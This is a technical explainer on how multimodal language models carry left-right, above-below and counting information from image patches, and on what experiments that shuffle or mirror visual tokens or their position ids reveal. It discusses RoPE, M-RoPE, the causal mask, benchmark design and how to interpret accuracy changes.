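# Left-right, above-below and counting errors in multimodal models when visual tokens are permuted

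## How an image's layout reaches the language model

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text. Most open models of this kind cut an image into small squares (patches), turn each patch into a vector (a visual token), and place these vectors in the language model's input next to the words of the question. The input is a list, whereas an image has rows and columns, so the conversion from grid to list has to preserve facts such as "the cup is to the left of the plate". To test how this information gets through, researchers shuffle or mirror the tokens, or their position information, and then ask the same questions about left and right, above and below, or number. The wrong answers may fit the rearranged layout, look like guesses or keep giving the same reply, and this pattern is evidence about where the model gets its information about layout.

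### From pixels to a list

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 by connecting a vision encoder to a language model through a small network. It is about the simplest model of its type. The vision encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and the language model is Vicuna.

LLaVA-1.5 processes each image at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. In general, an image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of width P. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where attention shares information between patches. In each layer, the encoder scores each patch against every patch, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of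 vectors computed from those patches. Each final vector therefore represents one patch but can also contain information about the rest of the image, including where the patch lies in it.

The middle network, called the projector, then converts each of the 576 vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors. The projector was a single matrix in the first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and has two layers in LLaVA-1.5. Both versions process each vector separately, so they move no information between patches.

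The model then flattens the grid into a list, row by row from the top, with each row running left to right, and places the 576 tokens before the question. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't mark where each row ends, but its grid is always 24 by 24, so the language model can learn during training that the 25th token belongs directly beneath the first. Liu and colleagues added a row-end token to LLaVA-1.5-HD, a high-resolution variant, because its images vary in shape and the language model needs a way to determine their width.

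Among newer models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL keeps images at roughly their original size and merges each block of two by two neighbouring patches into one visual token, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Only four of its encoder's 32 layers attend across the whole image, and the rest restrict attention to windows of 8 by 8 patches. *InternVL3* (2025) describes a model that cuts large images into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and represents each tile with 256 visual tokens, one for every four patches. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of its encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Anyone who reorders its visual tokens must reorder these features the same way, or they will be added to the wrong tokens.

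Inside the language model, attention runs in one direction only. A causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the scores become weights, which gives those tokens a weight of zero:

$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}(A + M), \qquad M_{ij} = 0 \text{ for } j \le i, \quad M_{ij} = -\infty \text{ for } j > i.$$

Here $A$ holds the scores, $i$ is the token that attends and $j$ is the token it attends to. The token for the top left corner of the image therefore cannot attend to any other part of the image. The token for the bottom right corner can attend to all of it, as can the words of the question, which come after the image.

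### Four carriers of layout

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of the patches, the position code inside the vision encoder, and the position ids and order of the tokens in the language model. Ids and order can vary independently, so this section treats them as separate carriers of layout information, for a total of four.

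The content of an image patch can reveal direction even without position information. A cup's handle points one way, letters read from left to right, and a patch showing the foot of a vase touching wood suggests that the vase stands on something.

The encoder position code is the row and column information that the vision encoder attaches to each patch. Some encoders use a learned absolute position embedding, a table with one vector for each place in the grid. The encoder adds each place's vector to whatever patch is there, once, before the first layer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, these vectors start with no information about rows and columns, and the model learns all of it in training. CLIP and the encoder of InternVL3 also use a table of this kind.

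Qwen2.5-VL instead uses rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. RoPE adds nothing to the tokens. It acts on the two vectors from which attention computes a score, the query of the token that attends and the key of the token it attends to. It splits each of them into pairs of numbers, treats every pair as a point in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose the query stands at position $m$, the key at position $n$, and $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$. Then

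$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_m^\top R_n k = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k .$$

Rotating back by $m$ steps and forward by $n$ steps is the same as rotating by $n-m$ steps, so the positions affect the score only through their difference, and shifting both tokens by ten places leaves it unchanged. Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed. In the standard recipe, given in *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026), pair $i$ of a vector with $d$ entries rotates by $10000^{-2i/d}$ radians per position, which is one radian for the first pair and about a ten-thousandth of a radian for the last. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder applies rotations for the row and the column in every layer. Qwen3-VL's encoder uses both an absolute position table and rotations.

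Position ids serve the same purpose in the language model, usually through RoPE. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3 number the tokens in a single sequence, and each visual token gets one number, just as a word does. InternVL3 was trained with steps smaller than one between visual tokens so that long inputs use fewer positions, but Cui and colleagues note that the released code uses steps of one at inference.

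The Qwen models give each token three numbers, for time, height and width, under the name multimodal RoPE or M-RoPE. All tokens of one image share the same time id, and their height and width ids are their row and column. Words get the same number three times over, which turns the scheme back into ordinary RoPE for text. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) gives the formula: M-RoPE splits the query or key $x$ into three chunks and rotates each by its own id,

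$$\text{M-RoPE}(x) = \left(R_t\, x^{(t)},\; R_h\, x^{(h)},\; R_w\, x^{(w)}\right).$$

Two patches of the same image have a time difference of zero, so their relative position depends only on how many rows and columns apart they are.

The three chunks rotate at different speeds. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) points out that in the original version, time gets the fast rotations, height the middling ones and width the slow ones. According to Cui and colleagues, the fastest width rotation in Qwen2.5-VL is only 0.000178 radians per column, so the width id hardly affects the score. Qwen3-VL distributes fast and slow rotations evenly among the three. The Qwen team made this change for long videos, but it also gives width some of the fast rotations.

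The last carrier of layout information is token order. It is easy to confuse with position ids because they are normally assigned in token order, but it has a separate effect through the causal mask.

### Why order matters only with a mask

Take a transformer with no position information and no mask. A token with query $q$ attends to tokens with keys $k_j$ and contents $v_j$, and (leaving out a constant scaling) receives

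$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j}} .$$

Both sums run over all the tokens, and the order of the terms does not change a sum. If the visual tokens are shuffled, the word "left" in the question therefore receives the same vector as before, and each visual token gets the same output at its new place in the list. The other operations in a transformer layer process each token separately, so the same holds in the next layer. The model's final answer therefore cannot depend on the order of the visual tokens, however many layers there are.

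Position ids break this by making the attention score depend on the offset. The causal mask also breaks it, even without position ids, because the sums for token $i$ stop at $i$. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) draws the same contrast between attention with and without a causal mask. Moving a visual token earlier in the list shortens its sums and lengthens those of the tokens it moves past.

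Without position ids, the order of the visual tokens can affect the words after the image only from the second layer on. In the first layer, each of these words sums over every visual token, so the result is the same for any order. But the visual tokens' own first-layer sums change with the order, and the words can pick up that difference in later layers.

Work on text models shows that the causal mask can convey position in practice. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained causal language models with no position encoding and found them competitive with standard ones. They conjecture that the model can infer how many tokens precede each token, and so roughly where it is in the sequence. The mask also contributes in models with RoPE. RoPE scores contain only the offsets between tokens, but the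 attention sum gains a term with each successive token, and *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) traces part of these models' absolute position information to this. Only experiments can determine whether a multimodal model uses token order to tell left from right.

### A cup and a plate on a 4 by 4 grid

In a small example, a model divides an image into a 4 × 4 grid of patches and makes one visual token from each. One patch contains a cup and another contains a plate. If rows, columns and positions are counted from zero, the token for the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ is at position $4r + c$ in the list.

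| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 1 | 4 (cup) | 5 | 6 | 7 (plate) |
| Row 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Row 3 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

With one-dimensional ids, the plate is three places after the cup. But place 6 is also three places after place 3, although it is one row down and one column to the left. An offset of three can therefore mean either "to the right" or "below and to the left", and the language model would need more information, such as the first token's column, to distinguish them. M-RoPE avoids this ambiguity by using separate row and column offsets, which are (0, 3) in the first case and (1, −1) in the second.

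If someone cuts the picture into its 16 squares and shuffles them at random before the encoder runs, the cup may end up at place 10. The encoder then gives it the code for row 2, column 2, and the language model gives it the id and list position for place 10. Only the picture inside the square stays the same. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of shuffle in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, with grids from 2 by 2 up to 14 by 14. Coarser grids keep more of the original layout inside each piece.

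Lee and colleagues also shuffled the visual tokens after the projector, when the encoder had already finished. The cup's token started with the code for row 1, column 0, and it keeps whatever trace of that code remains, wherever it moves in the list. In LLaVA-1.5 the ids follow the places in the list, so a token that moves to place 10 also takes id 10, and the shuffle changes both order and ids. To separate the two, Cui and colleagues either move each token to a new place with its old id, or leave the tokens in place and change only their ids.

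Mirroring the ids is an example of the second kind. Under M-RoPE, width id $w$ becomes $w_{\min} + w_{\max} - w$, so the cup's id changes from 0 to 3 and the plate's from 3 to 0. In a model with one-dimensional ids, the numbers are reversed within each row, so the cup gets 7 and the plate gets 4. The encoder's column numbers can also be mirrored by changing $w$ to $W - 1 - w$ before the encoder runs, where $W$ is the number of columns in the grid.

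Finally, flipping the image itself moves the cup to place 7 and makes its handle point the other way. The encoder code, id and position in the list of the patch with the cup all change to those of place 7. In the table, "new" means that this patch has a different value than in the original image.

| Edit | Picture inside the patch | Encoder position code | Position id | Token order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
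| Shuffle of pixel patches | same | new | new | new |
| Shuffle of visual tokens (LLaVA-1.5) | same | same | new | new |
| Reordering in which tokens keep their ids | same | same | same | new |
| Mirror of position ids | same | same | new | same |
| Mirror of encoder position code | same | new | same | same |
| Real flip | mirrored | new | new | new |

### The two main sets of questions

Most of the experiments on left and right use CV-Bench or What'sUp. In *Cambrian-1*, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) made CV-Bench from older image collections with human-labelled objects and checked its 2,638 questions by hand. Of these, 650 ask where one object lies relative to another, 788 ask how many objects of some kind are present, and the rest are about depth and distance. In the relation questions, boxes mark the objects where it might be unclear which one is meant. Each relation question has two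 options, so guessing earns 50%. Cui and colleagues count 383 about left and right and 267 about above and below, and "left" and "above" are always option A. The counting questions offer numbers close to the right one (for four objects, say, two to six), and the right answer is sometimes zero.

Multimodal models make more errors in counting than in judging spatial relations. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 94.5% of the relation questions correctly but only 68.3% of the counting questions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 82.2% and 55.9%.

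CV-Bench images are ordinary scenes, in which some arrangements are far more common than others, and this can help a model guess the answer. To prevent this, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, used a camera on a tripod to take 820 pictures of the same household objects in every arrangement. A mug, for example, appears on a table, under it, to its left and to its right, so a model that always answers "on the table" is right for one picture in four.

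In half of What'sUp, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. The other half replaces "on" and "under" with "in front of" and "behind". Cui and colleagues take 412 questions from the first half (Kamath and colleagues give 408 photographs), divided equally between the horizontal and vertical axes. Each question offers all four relations as answers, so a model that stops answering "left" can switch to "right", "on" or "under", whereas a two-option question would leave it only one alternative. "On" and "under" differ slightly from CV-Bench's "above" and "below", because a mug on a table also touches it, and that contact is visible in the picture.

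## What each pattern of wrong answers would show

After the visual tokens or their position information are rearranged, a model asked the same question may give the same answers as before. Its answers may instead become correct for the new layout, and so wrong for the original image (layout-following answers). They may also scatter as if the model were guessing, or collapse into one reply regardless of the image, such as always "left" (a default answer). Layout-following answers are the best evidence that the model gets direction from the token order or position information that was edited. Guesses and default answers may only reflect disruption, where the edit damaged the input and the new layout did not affect the answers.

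### A model that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a model answers 90% of two-option left-right questions correctly before the columns of one carrier are mirrored. If the model takes left and right from that carrier alone, its answers will now match the mirrored layout on 90% of the questions and the real image on 10%. If mirroring leaves the model guessing, accuracy will be about 50%. If the model doesn't use the carrier, accuracy will stay at 90%.

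A random shuffle of the columns gives much less clear results. It is equally likely to keep or reverse the order of any two objects in different columns. In the 4 by 4 grid with the cup in column 0 and the plate in column 3, 12 of the 24 possible column orders keep the cup on the left and 12 put it on the right. Let $a$ be the accuracy of a layout-following model before the edit, and $r$ the share of questions on which the edit reverses the two objects. Its accuracy after the edit is

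$$(1-r)\,a + r\,(1-a).$$

For a mirror, $r = 1$ and the result is $1-a$, or 10% in the example. For a random column shuffle, $r = \tfrac12$ and the result is one half, whatever $a$ is. A model that follows the shuffled layout closely therefore scores the same as a model that guesses. A model that starts at 60% can lose only ten points to such a shuffle, so we can learn little from a small drop in a weak model.

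A model that always answers "left" scores the share of questions whose correct answer is "left". Cui and colleagues report that this is 47.8% on CV-Bench.

| Outcome | Accuracy after a width mirror | Accuracy after a random column shuffle | Share of "left" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers unchanged | 90% | 90% | about half |
| Layout-following | 10% | 50% | about half |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | about half |
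| Always "left" | about 50% | about 50% | all |

The last column shows why researchers need to report the distribution of answers as well as accuracy. When Cui and colleagues gave every column the same code in the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 99.2% of the answers were "left". Accuracy fell to about one half, which on its own would look like guessing.

Accuracy can be just as hard to interpret with four options. In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the encoder's column codes and reported accuracy for each relation in What'sUp. LLaVA-OneVision, a later model of the LLaVA family, then answered 48.5% of the "left" questions and 47.6% of the "right" ones correctly, and still got most of the "on" and "under" questions right. It may have followed the shuffled columns, or it may have still detected that the mug was beside the chair and guessed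 the side. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored zero on both "left" and "right", which fits none of the simple outcomes. Chance would give 25%, always answering "left" would get every "left" question right, and following the shuffled layout would leave a fair share of both relations correct. The answers must have been "on", "under" or something outside the list, but accuracies alone can't show which.

### Comparing answers question by question

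A better test, used by Cui and colleagues, counts the questions on which the mirrored carrier and a real flip of the image lead to the same answer, whether or not it is correct. This count needs a baseline, because the model's original answer may already match its answer to the flipped image. On a two-option question, that happens only when the model gets exactly one of the two images right, so a model that is 90% accurate on both gives matching answers on at most 20% of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B does so on 46%, mostly because it answers "left" both times, so its high agreement after mirroring would be weaker evidence that mirroring the carrier has the same effect as flipping the image.

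Most of this problem goes away if we keep only geometry-consistent items, the questions that the model answers correctly on both the original image and the actually flipped one. A model that always says "left" has none, since it can't be right about both an image and its mirror image. The 90% model keeps at least 80% of its questions, and if it follows the layout, a mirror should change all of those answers. A model that guesses on both images still gets both right on a quarter of the questions. The filter also shrinks the data, to 186 of 383 left-right questions for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and Cui and colleagues adopted it only after their main runs.

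Within these items, it helps to separate the answers that were originally "left" from those that were "right", because a model that follows the layout changes both kinds, while one that falls back to "left" changes only the "right" answers. Reversing the order of the options shows whether the model defaults to the word "left" or to the first option. On CV-Bench, "left" always comes first, and Cui and colleagues resolve exact ties in favour of the first option in most of their runs, so a damaged model that gives both options the same score would look like one that defaults to "left".

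For random shuffles, one can sort the shuffles by what they do to the two objects in the question. Cui and colleagues did this with the object boxes that come with many of CV-Bench's source photographs. They assigned each box to the column that contains its centre, and then separated the shuffles that reverse the two objects from those that keep their order. They could place both objects in 57–63% of the geometry-consistent items, depending on the model. In the pure cases, the following shares of answers should change:

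| Outcome | Mirror | Shuffle that reverses the objects | Shuffle that keeps their order | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| Layout-following | 100% | 100% | 0% | "left" and "right" alike |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | "left" and "right" alike |
| Always "left" | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | only "right" |

Real models probably show a mix of these patterns. If a share $f$ of the answers follows the layout, a share $g$ are guesses and the rest do not change, then reversing shuffles change $f + g/2$ of the answers and order-keeping shuffles change $g/2$, so the difference between the two rates is $f$. If the rates were 70% and 20%, half of the answers would follow the layout and another 40% would be guesses. This assumes that the model guesses equally often under both kinds of shuffle.

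In all four models that Cui and colleagues tested this way, shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed more answers than shuffles that kept it, although the latter changed many too. They point out that a model could show this difference without comparing the objects' positions. It might ignore the plate and answer "left" whenever the cup is in the left half of the image, and shuffles that reverse the two objects also tend to move the cup across the middle.

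They also use a half-grid shift, which moves every column by half the width of the grid and wraps around at the edge. This swaps the two halves of the image without mirroring them. The cup goes from column 0 to column 2 and the plate from column 3 to column 1, so a layout-following model should change its answer as well. Two objects in the same half keep their order.

### Four options and the other axis

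The four options in What'sUp can show which relation a model switches to when its answer changes. After a width mirror, a model that follows the layout should change "left" to "right", its mirror relation (the opposite relation on the same axis). If the model instead picks at random from the three other options, it will choose the mirror relation one time in three.

If well over one third of the changed answers switch to the mirror relation, this suggests that the answers moved to the opposite side, but it isn't conclusive. A model that detects that the mug is beside the chair but guesses the side also changes its answers only to the mirror relation. It changes half of its answers, while a model that follows the layout changes nearly all of them. Telling the two apart therefore requires both the share of answers that change and the share of those changes that reach the mirror relation.

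An off-axis control applies the width mirror to above-below questions, or the height mirror to left-right ones. Mirroring a layout left to right doesn't change what is above what, so any changed answers come from disruption. If few answers change, the edit hasn't damaged the image in general, but it may still have damaged all the information about horizontal position. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's width code, above-below accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points, while left-right accuracy fell to about 50%. That edit was selective for one axis, but it didn't supply a new left-right direction.

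### Counting under permutation

An image of four cups still shows four cups when mirrored, so a model that follows the mirrored layout should count as accurately as before. Any loss of accuracy measures how much the permutation disrupts the model.

A mirrored encoder code could plausibly cause such damage by misaligning the parts of an object that spans several patches. Suppose a cup covers two neighbouring patches. Reversing the column numbers keeps the patches next to each other but swaps their sides, while the picture inside each patch stays the same. Under the new code, the two halves of the cup meet at their outer edges. A real flip avoids this mismatch because it also mirrors the picture inside each patch. Cui and colleagues did find that mirroring the encoder code lowers counting accuracy and that a real flip does not.

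Randomly shuffling the visual tokens keeps every piece of every cup but scatters them. If the language model tells objects apart by which tokens are neighbours, it might count one cup spread over four tokens as several, or count pieces of two cups that end up side by side as one cup. If it tells them apart by the content of the tokens, the shuffle should cause few counting errors.

*Counting Circuits* (2026) divides counting into two steps, telling the instances apart and turning them into a number. Errors caused by shuffling the visual tokens would probably arise in the first step. For the second step, the paper trains a classifier to predict the count from the average of all the object tokens. Reordering the tokens doesn't change their average, though in later layers the tokens themselves may already reflect their positions.

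The encoder may have done much of the first step before the language model receives the visual tokens. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's internal vectors whether two patches belong to the same object. The best probe accuracy was 82.9% for CLIP and 90.2% for DINOv2-Large, an encoder trained on images without captions. Always answering "different" would give 72.6%. Visual tokens that contain this information keep it when they are shuffled.

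The information is less reliable when an image contains several objects of one kind, as in counting questions. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that probes fail to separate two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes. Adjacency could still help a model in these cases.

Some models seem to use the token grid when they count. In *ResVision* (2026), researchers tracked which column of tokens received the most attention as a model counted a row of objects step by step. With 18 objects packed into 12 tokens, the peak reached column 10 at step 15 and stayed there. In a similar test with ten tokens, the model's counts were right at least 93.3% of the time when there were fewer objects than tokens, and never when there were more. A probe on the encoder's tokens could still recover the number,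 so the failure was in how the language model went through them. Shuffling the tokens would disrupt this movement of attention across the columns, so a drop in counting accuracy after a shuffle is consistent with the model using adjacency or token order. The drop could also occur because the shuffled input is unlike anything in training.

### Sufficient and necessary carriers

Mirroring a carrier and removing it are different tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference for activation patching, a technique that copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Copying values from a corrupted run into an intact one shows whether the intact values were necessary for the model's behaviour. Copying intact values into a corrupted run shows whether they are sufficient to restore that behaviour, and neither result implies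 the other.

Zhang and colleagues test whether the model needs a position code by shuffling it or blanking it out. Mirroring the positions tests whether the new positions are enough to produce the flipped-image answer with everything else unchanged. Cui and colleagues treat sufficiency as a matter of degree, measured by the share of questions on which the mirror alone reproduces that answer.

A toy model shows how the two can differ. Each carrier of position information contributes a score, positive for "left" and negative for "right", and the sign of the total determines the answer. For the cup and the plate, the encoder position code contributes 3 and the token order contributes 1.

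| Edit | Encoder position code | Token order | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | left |
| Mirror the encoder code | −3 | 1 | −2 | right |
| Remove the encoder code | 0 | 1 | 1 | left |
| Mirror the token order | 3 | −1 | 2 | left |
| Remove the encoder code and mirror the token order | 0 | −1 | −1 | right |

Here the encoder code can reverse the answer on its own, but the model doesn't need it to give the original answer. Token order seems to make no difference while the encoder code is intact, but it determines the answer once that code is gone.

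*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a more general result. The effect of replacing a carrier's value depends on the difference between its values for two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on its value for the current input. Neither effect limits the other without further assumptions. When a carrier is sufficient but not necessary, the paper attributes this to redundancy, as in the toy model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also warns against calling a component "the" mechanism just because changing it changes the output, and recommends testing in both directions.

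In the toy model, mirroring the token order halves the total from 4 to 2, but the answer is "left" both times, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the change. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the scores of the two options, which would reveal it. If the model follows the mirrored order, this difference should change sign, whereas if mirroring only disrupts the model, the difference should mostly shrink towards zero.

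This kind of redundancy exists in real models. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026; not the group that ran the mirror tests) showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another. They then removed the layout from the visual tokens by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

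When the encoder's layout information was intact, swapping only the squares' tokens between two runs did not reliably change the answer. When that information was removed, the same swap did change the answer if made in the middle layers of the language model, which had evidently computed an order of its own. The null result from the first swap alone would not have revealed this backup. Backups are often weaker than what they replace. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of text models in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

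Answers can also stay the same because the edit was too weak, as may happen with the width ids of Qwen2.5-VL, which barely affect attention. Or the questions may not require knowing the layout. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, saw little change in accuracy when they shuffled the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5, and concluded that the model treats an image largely as an unordered bag of tokens. But when they retrained the model to work with a single visual token per image, accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by at most 8.5%. They acknowledge that such benchmarks may not test detailed spatial reasoning, so they built a set of synthetic images in which coloured shapes appear at random positions and the answer depends only on position.

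## Randomly shuffling the tokens given to the language model

The simplest permutation test shuffles the visual tokens randomly just before they enter the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, this changes the tokens' order and position ids together, but not their contents. Qi and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B in March 2025, without retraining the model, and measured its accuracy on four benchmarks.

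| Benchmark | What it asks | Original order | Shuffled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | general questions about photographs | 78.2% | 77.35% | −0.85 |
| POPE | whether a named object is in the picture | 87.3% | 87.1% | −0.2 |
| GQA | questions that combine several facts about a scene | 61.36% | 58.62% | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D | spatial relations and counts | 56.59% | 56.26% | −0.33 |

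Qi and colleagues also asked the model to describe a photograph of a white cat, once with the tokens in order and once with them shuffled. Both times it described a large white cat sitting on a rug and looking surprised. The first description also mentioned a chair in the background, and the second put the cat in the centre of the scene. They call this behaviour a "bag-of-tokens" tendency, after the bag-of-words representation of text, which records a document's words but not their order.

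The POPE result is expected, because a token that shows part of a dog is enough to establish that there is a dog, wherever the token is in the list. GQA requires more combining of facts and had the largest drop in performance. The CV-Bench 2D result is surprising, because nearly half of the benchmark's questions are about the relative positions of two objects.

### What a third of a point can hide

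The CV-Bench 2D score combines 650 relation questions with 788 counting questions. If every question has the same weight, a loss of 0.33 points is a net loss of about five correct answers. Many more answers may have changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

If shuffling flips the same share $c$ of right and wrong answers to two-option questions, an accuracy of $a$ changes by $c(1-2a)$, which is close to zero for a model near 50%. If counting accuracy stayed the same, the whole loss came from the relation questions, whose accuracy fell by 0.73 points. That would mean 3.7% of the relation answers changed for a model that starts at 60% on these questions, or 18% for one that starts at 52%. Qi and colleagues give no separate starting accuracy for relations, and a model with 56.59% overall could be close to guessing on them. Counting accuracy may also have risen while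 relation accuracy fell. The pooled score doesn't separate left-right from above-below questions or show which answers replaced which.

Randomly shuffling single tokens would reveal little about direction, even with a full list of the answers, because it gives the model hardly any new layout to follow. Suppose a cup and a plate each cover 40 of the 576 patches. The shuffle scatters the tokens of both objects over the whole grid, so each object's average column lies near the middle, and the two averages typically differ by about one and a half columns out of 24. A model that judged left and right entirely from token order would have almost no information about direction, so it would guess or give a default answer. A random shuffle can therefore show that a model needs the order, but it can't produce answers that clearly follow a new layout, as mirroring the tokens can.

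### Coloured shapes in random places

Qi and colleagues built a synthetic test of 500 images, each showing two to six coloured shapes, with 100 images for each number of shapes. Within each group, only the positions of the shapes vary, so knowing which shapes are present doesn't reveal the answer. They asked six questions about each image, three about absolute position, such as which colour is at the bottom, and three about relative position, such as whether the circle is below the square. The questions identify the shapes by colour, form or both.

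With its tokens in order, LLaVA-1.5 answered 56.6% of these questions correctly. It scored 76.3% on average on absolute position and 36.9% on relative position. Cui and colleagues report that shuffling the tokens sharply lowers accuracy on this benchmark but barely changes the CV-Bench score. They conclude that the language model can depend on token positions and that standard benchmarks can hide this.

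The fall in score contradicts the strict version of the bag-of-tokens reading. If LLaVA-1.5 ignored the order and ids of its visual tokens, a shuffle could not lower its score on any benchmark. General damage to object recognition probably did not cause the fall, since the same shuffle lowered the POPE score by only 0.2 points, though POPE's questions are not about coloured shapes. The fall does not show what the model used the positions for. It may compare where two shapes are, or it may only need the tokens of one shape to be next to each other to recognise that shape.

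A later version of the work by Qi and colleagues adds two more direct measures. The Position Sensitivity Index measures how much the model relies on token order. The RoPE sensitivity probe applies an extra rotation to the keys of the visual tokens to measure how much the model depends on rotary position information. Because RoPE scores depend only on the offsets between tokens, rotating a key by a few extra steps has the same effect as moving its token by that many places. If all visual keys get the same extra rotation, the image moves as a block relative to the words of the question, and its tokens keep their order. A weak response to such a rotation would show that the distance between question and image matters little, but the model could still depend on the order of the visual tokens.

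### Do long vectors drown out position?

Qi and colleagues attribute the small losses on photographs to the norms, or lengths, of the token vectors. They measured the norms of tokens entering the language model for 5,000 image-text pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Visual tokens had norms between about 10 and 1,000, while word tokens had norms between about 0.3 and 1.

Their argument starts from the attention score, which for a query $q$ and a key $k$ with $d$ entries is $\lVert q\rVert \lVert k\rVert \cos\phi / \sqrt{d}$. They treat $\phi$ as the angle that RoPE controls. If longer token vectors produce longer keys, visual tokens should get huge scores and take nearly all the attention. A model trained to write coherent text would then learn to scale these scores down, which would fit earlier measurements in which visual tokens received little attention in most layers.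 The last step concerns the weight $\alpha_j$ that a word gives to visual token $j$, whose score is $s_j$:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial \phi} = \alpha_j \left( \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \phi} - \sum_k \alpha_k \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \phi} \right).$$

Because of the factor $\alpha_j$ in front, the weight of a token that receives little attention changes little when its position changes. Position would then have little influence on the answer.

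This derivation has two problems. First, in their account of the scores, Qi and colleagues assume that queries and keys grow with the token vector, which isn't true of Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5. Vicuna divides each token vector by the root mean square of its entries before it computes queries and keys, so making a vector 100 times longer leaves its key practically unchanged.

The second problem is that a small weight does not hide the differences between visual tokens. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores:

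$$\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_k} = e^{\,s_j - s_k}.$$

If the model lowers the attention scores of all visual tokens by the same amount, their weights shrink but keep the same ratios to one another. If it multiplies the scores by a small factor, differences due to content shrink along with those due to position. In both cases, position doesn't lose influence relative to content, which the model clearly still uses.

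Norms could matter by another route. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Bias*, analyse the same gap between visual and word tokens in models that normalise before each layer's computation. They find that it leads to an "asymmetric update dynamic". Each layer in such a model adds an update to the unnormalised vector:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + F(\text{norm}(x)).$$

The size of the update doesn't grow with $x$, so it turns a long vector less than a short one. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees and a vector of length 100 by about half a degree. Visual tokens with large norms would therefore change little in the early layers. They would pick up little information from one another, including any information about their order that the causal mask makes available. Token order would then carry less information about layout, but attention from the question's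 words could still use the visual tokens' position ids.

Qi and colleagues tested their account by retraining LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens rescaled to the typical norm of word tokens. In a second model, they also added features from the encoder's intermediate layers, which contain more local spatial detail. The absolute and relative position columns below each average three question types.

| Model | Absolute position | Relative position | All synthetic questions | CV-Bench 2D |
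|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.3% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Rescaled tokens | 79.6% | 39.0% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| Rescaled tokens and intermediate features | 83.4% | 46.2% | 64.8% | 58.7% |

Rescaling helped a little, but not in the way we would expect if it had made suppressed positional information usable. About half of the gain on the synthetic questions came from questions about the colour at an absolute position, and accuracy on the relative position of shapes fell by 1.6 points. Adding the intermediate features raised relative accuracy by another 7.2 points, over three times as much as rescaling alone.

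That second gain fits a competing explanation of the CV-Bench result, that the visual tokens already contain information about their positions when they leave the encoder. A shuffled list would then still indicate that the cup was on the left. Qi and colleagues suggest something similar, that spatial detail inside the tokens makes the language model less dependent on its own position information.

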